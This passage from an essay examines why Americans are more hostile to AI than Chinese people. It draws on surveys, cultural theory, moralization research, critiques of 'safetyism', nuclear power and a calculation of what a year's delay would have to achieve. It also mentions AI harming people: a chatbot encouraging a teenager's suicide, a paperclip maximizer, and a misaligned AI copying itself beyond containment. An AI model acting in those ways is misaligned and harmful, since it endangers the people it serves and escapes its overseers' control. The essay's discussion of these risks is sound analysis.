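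A fixed national culture can't explain this hostility, because Americans used to like new technology. In an Asia Times article from December 2025, the economics writer Noah Smith lists the car, air travel, television, the computer and the internet among the inventions they largely embraced. ITIF and Pethokoukis avoid this objection by arguing that the culture changed. But their dates for the change are about forty years apart, and if Americans turned Down Wing in the 1970s, they did so just before they welcomed the personal computer and the internet.

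ITIF's date fits that history better. But Krugman noted that most Americans still thought well of technology companies in 2015, and the large rise in concern about AI came in 2023. The arrival of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that timing than the possibility that the elite turned against technology first and everyone else followed a decade later.

The evidence that educated people are leading the opposition to AI is mixed. In Anthropic's survey, Americans with postgraduate degrees worried more about job losses than those who had not gone past high school. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, however, people with less education were generally more likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. AI experts, an unrepresentative part of the educated elite, are far more optimistic than the public. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of them expect AI to be good for how people do their jobs, compared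 with 23% of American adults.

In polls, far more Americans expect AI to destroy jobs than fear for their own. Many of them seem to be worrying about other people, so the polls don't fit well with selfishness or with ITIF's claim that Americans no longer worry about others.

Attitudes to AI also change faster than we would expect if they came from a deep national outlook. The share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. From 2022 to 2025, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. ITIF presumably includes both countries when it describes "most of Europe" as pessimistic.

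A more specific version of the cultural explanation is that films shaped attitudes to AI. The openDemocracy essay contrasts the killer robot of *The Terminator* with Chinese science fiction, in which large-scale engineering saves humanity. But Smith points out that American audiences also grew up with R2-D2, Wall-E and the helpful computer in *Star Trek*. *The Terminator*, released in 1984, did not stop Americans from buying home computers.

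Sacks's argument needs more than a difference in mood. Pessimism would have to produce strict regulation, and strict regulation would have to lose the race. China is a poor example of either. By the account in openDemocracy, some experts consider Chinese AI rules the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years, and developers must submit their models to regulators before release. An enthusiastic public and strict rules can evidently go together. Smith, who shares Sacks's worry about American pessimism, concedes in Noahpinion's *Is the U.S. in a "high-level equilibrium trap"?* that the United States has most of the world's best AI companies and researchers. Where hostility could slow the industry directly is in local fights over data centres. (Whether losing speed would be a bad thing is what safety advocates and accelerationists disagree about, and comparing levels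 of optimism doesn't settle it.)

### Slow growth, weak protection and distrust

Smith thinks Americans are pessimistic because of their economic experience. In his 2023 article, he argued that for most of the previous four decades, new technology had not raised their incomes broadly, as it used to, and that they had come to expect every invention, including AI, to create winners and losers.

He later also argued that for a comfortable person in a slow-growing country, change is mostly a threat. At 2% annual growth, living standards quadruple over a lifetime but rise by only about a fifth in ten years, and one spell of unemployment, one medical bankruptcy or a fall in house prices can wipe out that gain. Someone who grew up in modern China, by contrast, saw technology transform her family's life, and if a machine took her job, a booming economy would often offer a better one.

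In Ahram Online's interview *'Fear is a privilege'*, Payal Arora says she thinks people in the West are preoccupied with what they might lose, and people in poorer countries with what they might gain. She also points out that Western populations are older, but Ipsos found that a country's median age did not account for the pattern. In the United States, young adults have recently become the most worried.

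Smith acknowledges that South Korea and Singapore don't easily fit the idea that wealth makes people fearful. Both are rich, and about two-thirds of people in each are excited by AI. But they fit his argument about growth, since both became rich within living memory. Japan fits that argument less well, because it also grew very quickly within the lifetime of its older citizens, yet its people are neither excited nor nervous about AI.

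Smith says in a footnote that people who grow up with fast growth tend to become pessimistic when it slows, because they expected more. China's growth has slowed, and Asterisk puts youth unemployment at close to 17%. By that reasoning, Chinese optimism about AI should soon start to fade, if it hasn't already. The 2026 figure of 85% shows no sign of this, but an average can hide a change among young people, as it did in the United States.

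Ipsos also found that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where most people expect it to help the national economy. That is consistent with Smith's explanation, but people who already like AI are likely to expect it to help the economy, so the correlation can't show which opinion came first.

Another economic explanation is that Americans have too little protection when things go wrong. Losing a job in the United States often means losing health insurance. This is close to Ted Chiang's argument about Denmark. Neither survey covered Denmark, but both covered Sweden. Swedes are less likely than Americans to be nervous about AI (55% against 64%) and much less likely to be more concerned than excited (31% against 50%). Germany and France show the same pattern.

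But Canadians have public health care and are just as nervous about AI as Americans. Italians have it too, and half of them are mainly concerned. Swedes have a welfare state and are less excited about AI than Americans. A good safety net may calm people a little, but it can't explain enthusiasm in China, where, as the history below suggests, people who lost their jobs could not rely on much help.

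Ipsos suggests that Americans are nervous about AI because they distrust their government. Only 31% of Americans trust it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries surveyed, and trust is very high in several of the countries where people are most excited about AI. The explanation is plausible, since it makes sense to fear a powerful technology if nobody competent is in charge of it.

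There are large exceptions, however. Japanese people are the least nervous in the survey, yet only 32% trust their government on AI. Indians are twice as trusting and more than twice as nervous. The American figure also depends on the wording. When Pew asked whether people trusted their country, rather than their government, to regulate AI "effectively", 44% of Americans said they did, double the share in Greece.

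In Pew's survey, people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. Trust may make people enthusiastic, or people who see little danger in AI may think any government could manage it. The trust explanation is untested for China because Stanford HAI's chart of trust in government has no Chinese figure. China's limits on free speech would be a serious reason to doubt such a figure.

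### The last bus

Two essays argue that China's apparent enthusiasm for AI is partly fear. The Asterisk essay begins with the 1990s, when the government exposed state-owned companies to the market and let many of them fail. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. Many also lost the housing, medical care, schools and pensions that their employers had provided. The government offered allowances and retraining, but the money was often too little or never arrived. In one case an official embezzled the subsidies of 556 workers.

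At the same time, the cities of the southern coast were getting rich. The Pearl River Delta's economy grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. People who saw both things happen concluded that the change was unstoppable and that anyone who missed it had only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this a "last bus" mentality. The last bus used to be learning English, then it was learning to code, and then it was AI. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026, retirees and office workers queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, even though the state had warned that it was insecure.

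On this account, a Chinese respondent who says that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may mean that she would fall behind if she ignored it. Asterisk complains that most survey questions are too crude to distinguish that belief from enthusiasm for the technology, and it is right about the question on benefits. But Ipsos also asked people directly whether AI products made them nervous, and fewer than half of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with 64% of Americans. This doesn't refute the essay, because people can fear being left behind without being nervous about AI products. But it does count against the essay's suggestion that worried Americans who look at China are looking "into a mirror".

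Indonesians, Thais and Malaysians are about as excited as the Chinese, but they did not live through China's layoffs. The last bus metaphor may describe how many Chinese people feel about AI without explaining the high survey figures. A comparison within China would be a better test. If memories of the 1990s drive the rush to adopt AI, attitudes in the north-eastern cities that lost their industry should differ from those on the southern coast. The exception would be if, as Asterisk argues, the mentality has since spread everywhere.

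The openDemocracy essay goes further back, to the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, when foreign powers plundered a China that had been slow to industrialise. Chinese schoolchildren learn a saying that the backward get beaten. The essay argues that most Chinese people see technology as something the country has to master or suffer from, which makes them "reluctant but pragmatic techno-optimists".

This is a cultural explanation too, but it is easier to defend than ITIF's because it cites specific events and what schools teach about them. The essay also gives several reasons unrelated to the Opium Wars. Its author thinks China is about a year behind the United States in AI and in the hype about it, and that AI has not yet created such visible fortunes there. Labour arbitrators have ruled that companies must retrain or reassign workers before replacing them with AI. The government has also publicly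 humbled the country's technology tycoons. If power critics are right about what angers Americans, that may help explain why people in China are less angry, though none of the surveys tests this.

People also have less reason to oppose something they believe they can't stop. Americans who dislike AI can vote, sue or attend a planning meeting. According to Asterisk, Chinese workers in the 1990s had no such choice, and the official message ever since has been that progress is irreversible. Americans may therefore be more hostile to AI partly because they think they can achieve more by objecting.

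Some people in China do object to AI. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu, and wrote in a letter that street-hailed taxis were "on the brink of extinction". The letter spread across the country, but driverless taxis still expanded to more places. If Frey is right that people resist machines that threaten their income, we would expect such protests in either country. We would also expect more of them in China if companies there start replacing large numbers of workers with AI, however excited people are about it now.

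## Do moral convictions and cultural outlooks drive opposition more than judgments of risk?

National culture explains only part of the gap between the United States and China, and outlooks also differ within each country. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that these outlooks determine which dangers people fear. Because there are far more dangers than anyone has time to worry about, they thought, each group picks out the ones that help it defend its preferred social order, often because it can blame them on people it already disapproves of.

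One of Douglas and Wildavsky's examples is the Lele, a people of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Lele suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and much else, but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they blamed on particular kinds of wrongdoing. Douglas and Wildavsky explained American fears about pollution in a similar way. In their account, environmental groups had trouble holding together because they could neither pay their members much nor order them about. An outside threat, which the groups could blame on large corporations and the government, gave members a reason to stay.

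Later cultural theorists sort outlooks by how strongly people identify with a group and how far rank and rules determine what each person may do. This gives four outlooks, which the last column of the table applies to AI.

| Outlook | Attachment to a group | Rank and rules | What people with this outlook should fear about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Strong | Strong | That it will escape the authorities who ought to control it |
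| Individualist | Weak | Weak | That regulators will stifle it |
| Egalitarian | Strong | Weak | That it will make powerful people more powerful |
| Fatalist | Weak | Strong | Whatever may happen, though they see no point in resisting |

On this theory, we would expect most power critics to be egalitarians and most accelerationists to be individualists.

Reviewers complained that the book reduced pollution to a symptom of environmentalists' social needs. The New York Times printed the political theorist Langdon Winner's review under the headline "Pollution as Delusion". A contaminated river makes people ill whatever social needs the protest against it serves. Douglas later replied that the dangers were real, and that she was explaining why people make a political issue of some and ignore others. Her theory also applies to people who aren't afraid. Individualists may play down the dangers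 of AI because they dislike regulation, just as egalitarians may play them up because they dislike big companies.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, turned the theory into survey questions that place people on two scales, one from individualist to communitarian and the other from hierarchical to egalitarian. He also proposed a psychological mechanism, which he calls cultural cognition. An opinion about climate change, for example, can mark someone as a member of a group. She may lose friends if she gives it up, but her opinion makes no difference to the climate. She therefore has a reason, perhaps without noticing it, to believe the evidence that suits her group. In one of Kahan's experiments, people were more willing to accept that a well-qualified scientist was an expert if his conclusions matched the view common among people with their outlook.

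Kahan's mechanism can explain how Republicans and Democrats swapped positions on AI within three years, because people can follow their group to a new position. The swap is harder to explain with the 1982 theory, since few people can have changed their whole outlook in that time.

### Do outlooks predict opinions of AI?

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) adapted Kahan's scales to study AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* In May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults, with four questions each on individualism, egalitarianism, dislike of risk and scepticism about technology. They then asked whether AI should be used in general and for purposes such as policing, medical diagnosis and weapons. Their statistical model fitted the answers better when it let these values influence opinions of AI. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*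 (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, found that individualists were more positive, as cultural theory predicts.

But a comparison with AI students suggests that outlooks can't be the main influence. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues gave the same questions to 425 people finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom worked in technology. The students were less individualist than the public by 0.53 points and more egalitarian by 0.26, on scales where a point is about one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out people's scores are). According to cultural theory, they should have been warier of AI, but their support for its use was 1.17 points higher than the public's on a five-point scale. Something else about them, such as their knowledge, income or choice of career, must have outweighed those two values.

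The students were also less sceptical about technology, but one of the four statements on that scale was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Anyone who agrees has already judged technology to be risky, so agreement can't count as a cultural outlook that competes with judgments of risk. Another statement was that new technologies are more about making profits than improving people's lives, which is what power critics say.

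O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also had to assume that values shape opinions of AI and not the other way round. That was reasonable in 2021, when few people had thought much about AI, but today someone could become sceptical about technology because of AI. The survey only partly tested the original theory because it did not measure the hierarchical or fatalist outlooks separately, a known weakness of Kahan's scales.

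The much larger international analysis by Flanders and Nungsari also suggests that outlooks play a modest role, since people with similar general values often disagreed about AI. The best predictor of views on AI across their 24 national samples was a belief that science and technology make the world better, which is again very close to an opinion about AI. Some values were linked to different views in different groups. A more secular way of thinking went with favourable views of AI among secular moderates, but possibly with unfavourable views among people who trusted institutions and joined civic groups. This is some evidence against theories in which an outlook always makes people fear the same things.

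### Have people turned AI into a moral issue?

People with different outlooks can share a moral objection. An egalitarian and a conservative churchgoer might both think it wrong to sell AI girlfriends to lonely teenagers. Psychologists call it moralization when a practical preference becomes a conviction about right and wrong, as happened with many people's views on smoking.

The psychologists Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues looked for this change in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 working paper. They first measured how much moral language appeared in news headlines from 2018 to 2024. AI attracted about as much as genetically modified food and vaccines, two technologies that many people oppose on moral grounds. A Marginal Revolution blog post with the same title, which reprints a summary of the research, puts the number of headlines at 69,890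 and says that AI ranked above both. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

Headlines are better evidence about journalists than about the public. A story about a criminal who used AI to defraud pensioners would naturally contain moral language, even if its writer had nothing against AI. But the timing suggests a possible link to public opinion, because concern about AI in Pew's surveys also jumped between 2022 and 2023.

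The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans in three further studies. They asked about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of people opposed a given use outright. To find out whether the opponents' objections were moral, the researchers tested for three signs of an absolute conviction:

- Consequence insensitivity means that a person would still object however much good the technology did and however little harm.
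- Quantity insensitivity means that a small amount of it seems as wrong as a large amount.
- Universalism means that it seems wrong everywhere, even in a society that accepts it.

Most opponents showed all three signs, but they are still a minority of the public. If just over half of the opponents were insensitive to consequences, they would make up about 3% of all respondents for the most accepted use and 22% for the least accepted. According to an abstract of an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, based on two studies, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses (art, companionship and legal tools) but not for chatbots, the kind of AI that people are most likely to have tried.

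The final study tested whether these convictions affect what people do. Participants from two of the surveys returned 75 or 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. They used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralization.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the survey answers were sincere, because people gave up a benefit, in some cases more than a year and a half after answering the questions. It is less clear that they did so for moral reasons. Somebody who thinks AI makes too many mistakes would also avoid it, and might have scored high on moralization because she thinks it wrong to sell unreliable tools. The result also concerns personal use of AI, and a person who won't use a chatbot may not want to ban chatbots or protest against a data centre.

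### One feeling or many judgments?

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single factor best explained people's moral attitudes to the different uses of AI. Roughly speaking, someone who condemned AI art was more likely than other people to also condemn AI legal advice. The researchers take this as a sign that people have a general moral feeling about AI and don't weigh the risks and benefits of each use. In the abstract of the earlier version, they go further and say the result supports the idea that moral attitudes come first and rationalizations follow.

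A single factor is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. It shows that the attitudes go together, but several things could connect them. Someone who believes that AI companies lie about their products, or that every AI system makes things up, has a practical reason to distrust all AI products. A survey that measures feelings and arguments at the same time also can't establish which came first.

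O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found something similar in 2021. The public's support for AI varied little across six uses, including policing, medicine and weapons, while the AI students distinguished sharply between them. The public may have been reacting to AI in general, or people may have given similar answers because they knew too little about the uses to distinguish between them.

People can still see large differences between uses when a single factor underlies their attitudes, just as pupils who do well in mathematics tend to do well in history even if one exam is much harder. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, found such differences when they covered more uses. They asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI decide criminal sentences, with each person rating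 12. Differences between the uses accounted for about 37% of the variation in how acceptable people found them, which would be surprising if everyone were just expressing one feeling about AI.

Participants also ticked which of five descriptions applied to each use: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Together these predicted very accurately how acceptable the public would find a use. Risk and benefit are the ordinary considerations that moral conviction is supposed to override. The other three are moral in a broader sense, but evidence can support or undermine the claim that a use reduces accountability. If a court lets defendants see and challenge how an AI system reached its recommendation, someone with that objection has a reason to change her mind.

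### Does an absolute objection have to be irrational?

The summary reprinted by Marginal Revolution concludes that when an opponent offers three reasons and each fails under mild scrutiny, "you’re probably not watching someone think. You’re watching someone feel." The paper gives some support for this, since people who moralized AI usually defended their position in practical terms.

But we would expect anyone trying to persuade people who don't share her principles to use practical language. A pacifist arguing with a finance minister may talk about the cost of the war. Having several reasons isn't suspicious either. A critic who learns that chatbots use less water than she thought can reasonably go on objecting, because her worries about accuracy and jobs are unaffected.

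The questions about consequences are also hard to interpret. Respondents have to imagine that AI has proved safe and beneficial, and some will not believe it, perhaps because they have heard companies promise it many times. Others will accept the premise and object to something else. An illustrator may agree that AI art pleases millions of people and harms nobody's health, but still say that the companies took her drawings without permission. Max Pascual, the Florida graduate who said that artists find the labour itself fulfilling, has a similar objection, which benefits to the audience don't answer.

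The finding about insensitivity concerns only opponents, so it can't show that they are more dogmatic than supporters. Supporters might be just as stubborn when asked whether they would still favour AI if it destroyed millions of jobs.

The moralization study also provides little evidence about opposition to building more powerful systems, which is the main concern of safety advocates and raises different questions from art generators and romantic companions. In a 2023 survey reported by Anthis and Ladak (2024), 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. That is a larger share than opposed any use in the moralization study, but it doesn't show how many would drop their support for the ban if someone proved such AI safe. The people who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop until someone could evaluate their systems made their opposition conditional on evidence.

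Inzlicht and Oldemburgo de Mello have discussed whether moralizing AI is reasonable. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Inzlicht calls AI "normal technology" and complains that otherwise smart people lose their minds if somebody praises it. He wants people to moralize as little as possible and to let evidence change the moral judgments they do make. He points out that majorities in many countries have condemned homosexuality absolutely, and that an absolute condemnation leaves no room for refutation.

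Two months later, Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) granted that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, but questioned whether it holds up against the evidence about AI and the psychology of moral conviction. Inzlicht says she criticized him too. She doesn't ask critics to give up their convictions, but she wants them to stay in the discussion and get their facts right, because companies can easily dismiss an inaccurate complaint.

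Inzlicht's example shows that absolute convictions can be badly wrong, but some have been right. Many abolitionists would have rejected slavery however profitable it was, and we don't think worse of them for that. So we can't judge people by their refusal to consider trade-offs without looking at what they are refusing. Inzlicht's description of AI as normal technology also assumes an answer to part of the dispute. Refusing AI whatever its benefits is odd if it is like a better spreadsheet, but makes more sense if it might end human control of the future, or if companion apps make money by keeping lonely people lonely. A psychological study of AI's opponents can't settle these questions about AI.

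### Perceived risk against ideology and trust

People's practical judgment of AI depends on the benefits they see in it as well as the risks. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that people felt worse about AI when they thought it risky, but that perceived benefits had a larger effect. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared Germany and China, and found that in Germany perceived benefit had a weight of 0.72 in people's overall judgment, against −0.34 for perceived risk. In China the two were nearly equal, at 0.48 and −0.46. Germans who dislike AI may therefore do so more because they see little benefit in it than because they fear it.

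Lundgren and Tallberg offer the most direct comparison of perceived risk with political ideology and trust. Separately from their experiment with invented policies, they asked the participants how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk to society. They classified people as left, centre or right using three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. They also measured trust in the government and in technology companies. The table shows how much each characteristic changed support for regulation with the others held constant.

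| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a risk, compared with an opportunity | +0.63 | Yes |
| High education, compared with low | +0.66 | Yes |
| High income, compared with low | +0.62 | Yes |
| Aged 65 or over, compared with 18–34 | +0.60 | Yes |
| High knowledge of AI, compared with low | +0.26 | Yes |
| High trust in technology companies, compared with low | +0.13 | No |
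| High trust in government, compared with low | +0.12 | No |
| Left-wing, compared with centre | +0.09 | No |
| Right-wing, compared with centre | −0.04 | No |

Perceived risk clearly matters more than ideology and trust, though education, income and age matter about as much as perceived risk. Together, all the factors in the analysis, including country, explained only 15% of the variation between people. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this part of the study in advance, so its results deserve less confidence than those of their main experiment.

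Support for regulation did not rise steadily with hostility to AI, either. People who saw AI mostly as an opportunity were slightly more supportive of regulation than people who placed themselves in the middle. Some of those in the middle probably had no strong opinion about AI or its regulation, but many people who like AI evidently want it regulated too.

Douglas and Wildavsky could also object to the method. In their theory, an outlook makes people hostile to a technology by making it seem dangerous, so an analysis that compares people who see the same amount of risk will miss that effect. The experiment partly answers this objection because Lundgren and Tallberg compared the left and the right without adjusting for perceived risk. Both groups had similar preferences, including on whether safety should come before innovation. However, three questions about economics are a crude measure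 of outlook, and would not distinguish a hierarchist from an egalitarian with the same economic views.

The survey did not measure moral conviction, so it can't show whether judgments of risk matter more. The two may also be hard to separate. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* notes that people who think a technology is risky tend to play down its benefits, and people who see great benefits tend to play down its risks. Somebody who already thinks AI is wrong may therefore also report that it is dangerous and useless. The influence can also run the other way. A father who reads that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself may decide at the same time that such products are dangerous and that selling them is wrong.

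## Is opposition to AI a form of safetyism?

Critics who complain of safetyism are describing people who want the new medicines AI could bring but insist that someone remove the danger first, however small it is and however many people die waiting. The complaint doesn't apply to an illustrator who would reject AI art even if it harmed nobody, because her objection isn't about safety.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the lawyer Greg Lukianoff popularized the word "safetyism" in *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), a book about American universities. In *The Safety Police*, they define it as a culture in which safety has become "a sacred value", so that people refuse to trade it off against other practical and moral concerns, "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger". Their examples were students who shouted down visiting speakers and judged speech by whether it was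 safe. They also thought that protection can backfire, because children whose parents shield them from every upset become more fragile, and adults then shield them even more.

During Covid, people began applying the word "safetyism" to whole populations, not just students. Micha Narberhaus, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Safetyism*, argued that the pandemic had shown that large parts of Western society valued safety above civil liberties. These uses of the word were not about AI.

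### Whom do the critics accuse?

Byrne Hobart, who writes a finance newsletter, and Tobias Huber, a technology founder, applied the word "safetyism" to AI in *Against Safetyism* (Hobart and Huber, 2023), five months after the release of ChatGPT. The website Pirate Wires published the piece with a note by its editor, Mike Solana. He thought concern about AI was generally justified, but that "AI safety people" and the writers entranced by them were a little out of control.

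The essay's opening, which RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* reprints, argues that stories of AI doom rest on questionable assumptions, such as that nobody can contain an AI or build safety measures into it, and that a superintelligent one will "invariably turn evil". The last of these is a poor description of what safety advocates fear. One of the essay's own examples is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything else to do so. The thought experiment is frightening because the AI does this without being evil.

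Hobart and Huber went further in their 2024 book *Boom*. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, they argued that AI safetyism had become so dominant in Silicon Valley that it could itself become an existential risk by holding back progress. This extends to society the older argument that overprotecting children harms them by making them fragile. But safetyism doesn't seem dominant, since no leading lab agreed to the pause that safety advocates asked for in 2023.

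Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, has a broader target, a "mass demoralization campaign" that he says has gone on for six decades under names including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "sustainability". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but goes on to attack unelected experts in their ivory tower. He portrays ordinary people mainly as victims, captured by these ideas and filled with resentment.

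Vice-President J. D. Vance accused regulators, especially European ones, of excessive caution. In Paris in February 2025 he said that conferences about new technology were often "too risk averse" and promised to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* quotes his best-known phrase, "hand-wringing about safety". He also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves. He later conceded that safety concerns mattered, according to All Global News' *JD Vance on AI*.

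Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, argued in lectures in 2025 that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). He called three people the Antichrist's "legionnaires": the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. A 2026 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things* describes the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks about safety and global coordination.

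Critics usually accuse safety advocates, regulators and experts of safetyism. David Sacks is an exception, because he blamed a national mood of pessimism. Even *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, which is hostile to nearly everyone who wants to restrain AI, treats "doomers" as only one faction, alongside unions protecting jobs, moralists who dislike AI "slop" and campaigners against biased algorithms. Anyone who calls a booing graduate a safetyist is extending an accusation that critics mostly made against other people.

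### The people who die waiting

The accusation rests on a serious argument. If AI can help cure diseases or prevent car crashes, slowing it down means that some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder". They are easier to overlook than the harm done by a dangerous product, because nobody can identify the patients whom a drug not yet invented would have saved, or sue on their behalf.

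Rules can make this blindness worse. Andreessen objects most to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it exists. The mild form means only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, while the strict form requires whoever wants to introduce a technology to prove that it is safe. Taken literally, the strict form defeats itself, because banning a technology can also be dangerous and nobody can prove that the ban is safe. In a reply to Andreessen, the economist John Quiggin (2023) points out that many sensible people endorse the principle. They presumably mean something closer to the mild form.

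The argument doesn't support a word as strong as "murder." We don't usually call it murder when a government spends money on roads instead of cancer research. And if failing to prevent a death counts as killing, so does taking a gamble that kills people. A company that released a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone would be responsible for 80 million deaths in expectation. Andreessen can't count the lives AI might save and leave out those it might end, an omission Fortune (2023) also noted.

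### Nuclear power as a warning

The best historical example of precaution doing harm is nuclear power, which accelerationists cite constantly. Andreessen recalls that President Nixon wanted the United States to build 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but it ended up with about a hundred reactors. Much of the electricity came from coal instead, and coal smoke kills people even when the power station works as designed. France, meanwhile, switched most of its electricity supply to reactors in about two decades, so it was possible to build them quickly.

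Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, gives a more careful version of this story. He praises much of the work on nuclear safety. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no casualties, partly because engineers had put the reactor inside a containment building. But he objects to the American system of review and approval, which in his view gave regulators no incentive to balance costs against benefits. Regulators get the blame if they approve a reactor that later fails, but not for the bronchitis caused when they reject one and a utility burns coal for another thirty years.

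That is a good reason to make regulators consider what is lost when they refuse approval. It is a weaker reason to reduce safety engineering. Reactors have such a good record partly because engineers worried about accidents, so the record doesn't show that the worry was unnecessary.

Nuclear power may also have stalled for reasons other than regulation. Reactors are expensive, and it is hard to tell how much of the expense comes from excessive rules and how much from building something large and complicated. Andreessen asserts that opponents of nuclear power invented the precautionary principle to stop it, but he offers no evidence. Quiggin thinks techno-optimists have picked the wrong technology. By 2023 the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar power a year, almost as much as the capacity of all existing nuclear plants. The growth of solar power shows that technology can advance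 quickly without reactors, although it came too late to spare people from coal smoke in the 1980s.

Nuclear power differs from AI mainly in its worst case. A reactor accident can poison a region for decades, but people elsewhere survive, find out what went wrong and improve the next reactor. If safety advocates are right about misaligned superintelligence, the first serious accident might leave no one to learn from it. Engineers also knew a great deal about what happens inside a reactor and could put a concrete shell around it. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent of that shell for an AI system that can copy itself to other computers.

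Reactors also had a known alternative, mostly coal, and researchers can estimate how many people coal kills. The alternative to faster AI is slower AI, with whatever medicine people develop in the meantime, so the number of deaths from delay is a forecast, as is the number of deaths from a catastrophe. Nuclear technology also includes bombs, and many people who want more reactors want strict international controls on enriched uranium too, and see no contradiction in this.

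### How much risk must a year's delay remove?

Andreessen gives no figure for the lives that slower AI would cost. But even an invented figure shows what the argument depends on.

Suppose AI will eventually lead to medical advances that prevent 10 million deaths a year. If everyone stopped developing AI for a year, all of those advances would arrive a year late, at a cost of 10 million lives. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. A year's delay then breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by

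10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00125,

which is 0.125 percentage points, or one chance in 800. If researchers used the year to bring the risk down from 5% to 4.8%, the delay would save 16 million lives in expectation and cost 10 million. If they got it down only to 4.95%, it would save 4 million and still cost 10 million.

A delay cannot remove more risk than there was to begin with, so the small size of an eighth of a percentage point does not settle the matter, though a safety advocate might think it does. The table shows what share of the original risk a one-year delay would have to remove to break even. In the last row, the delay results in 60 million deaths, roughly the number of people who die each year from all causes.

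| Lives lost through a year's delay | Break-even fall in the chance of catastrophe | Share of a 10% risk | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0125 points | 0.125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 10 million | 0.125 points | 1.25% | 12.5% | Impossible |
| 60 million | 0.75 points | 7.5% | 75% | Impossible |

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, as Evan Hubinger roughly does, should accept a delay that causes 10 million deaths if it removes one eightieth of that risk. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand should reject the same delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. They could reach these opposite conclusions while valuing safety equally and agreeing on the arithmetic, so neither has to be a safetyist or reckless.

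They could also agree about the risk and disagree about what a delay would achieve. A year's delay is useful if researchers spend it learning to detect and correct misaligned systems, but not if they would have learned the same things anyway or if companies only stockpile chips. It does harm if careful companies stop and careless ones catch up. If that raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would add 8 million expected deaths to the 10 million caused by delaying medical advances. The first year of a delay may also achieve more than the tenth. On these numbers, the delay should end once another year would lower the risk by less than 0.125 percentage points.

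The figure of 10 million is also disputable. Clinical trials take years, but a long trial doesn't by itself make delay less harmful, since a drug discovered a year late will also finish its trials a year late. Delay does much less harm if hospitals can test only so many drugs at once and promising ones are already waiting, because discovering more drugs sooner would then save few lives. The harm also depends on which AI systems are delayed. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and most proposals for a pause cover only the most powerful general-purpose models. Scientists use those models too, so a pause would probably slow some medical research, but not all of it.

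The sum counts only people alive today, although extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, which many safety advocates consider the main reason to be careful. Permanent technological stagnation could hurt later generations too. The sum also counts all deaths equally, even though the patients whom new medicine would save may be much older on average than the victims of a catastrophe. And it leaves out disasters that kill few people, such as a dictator using AI to take permanent control of a country.

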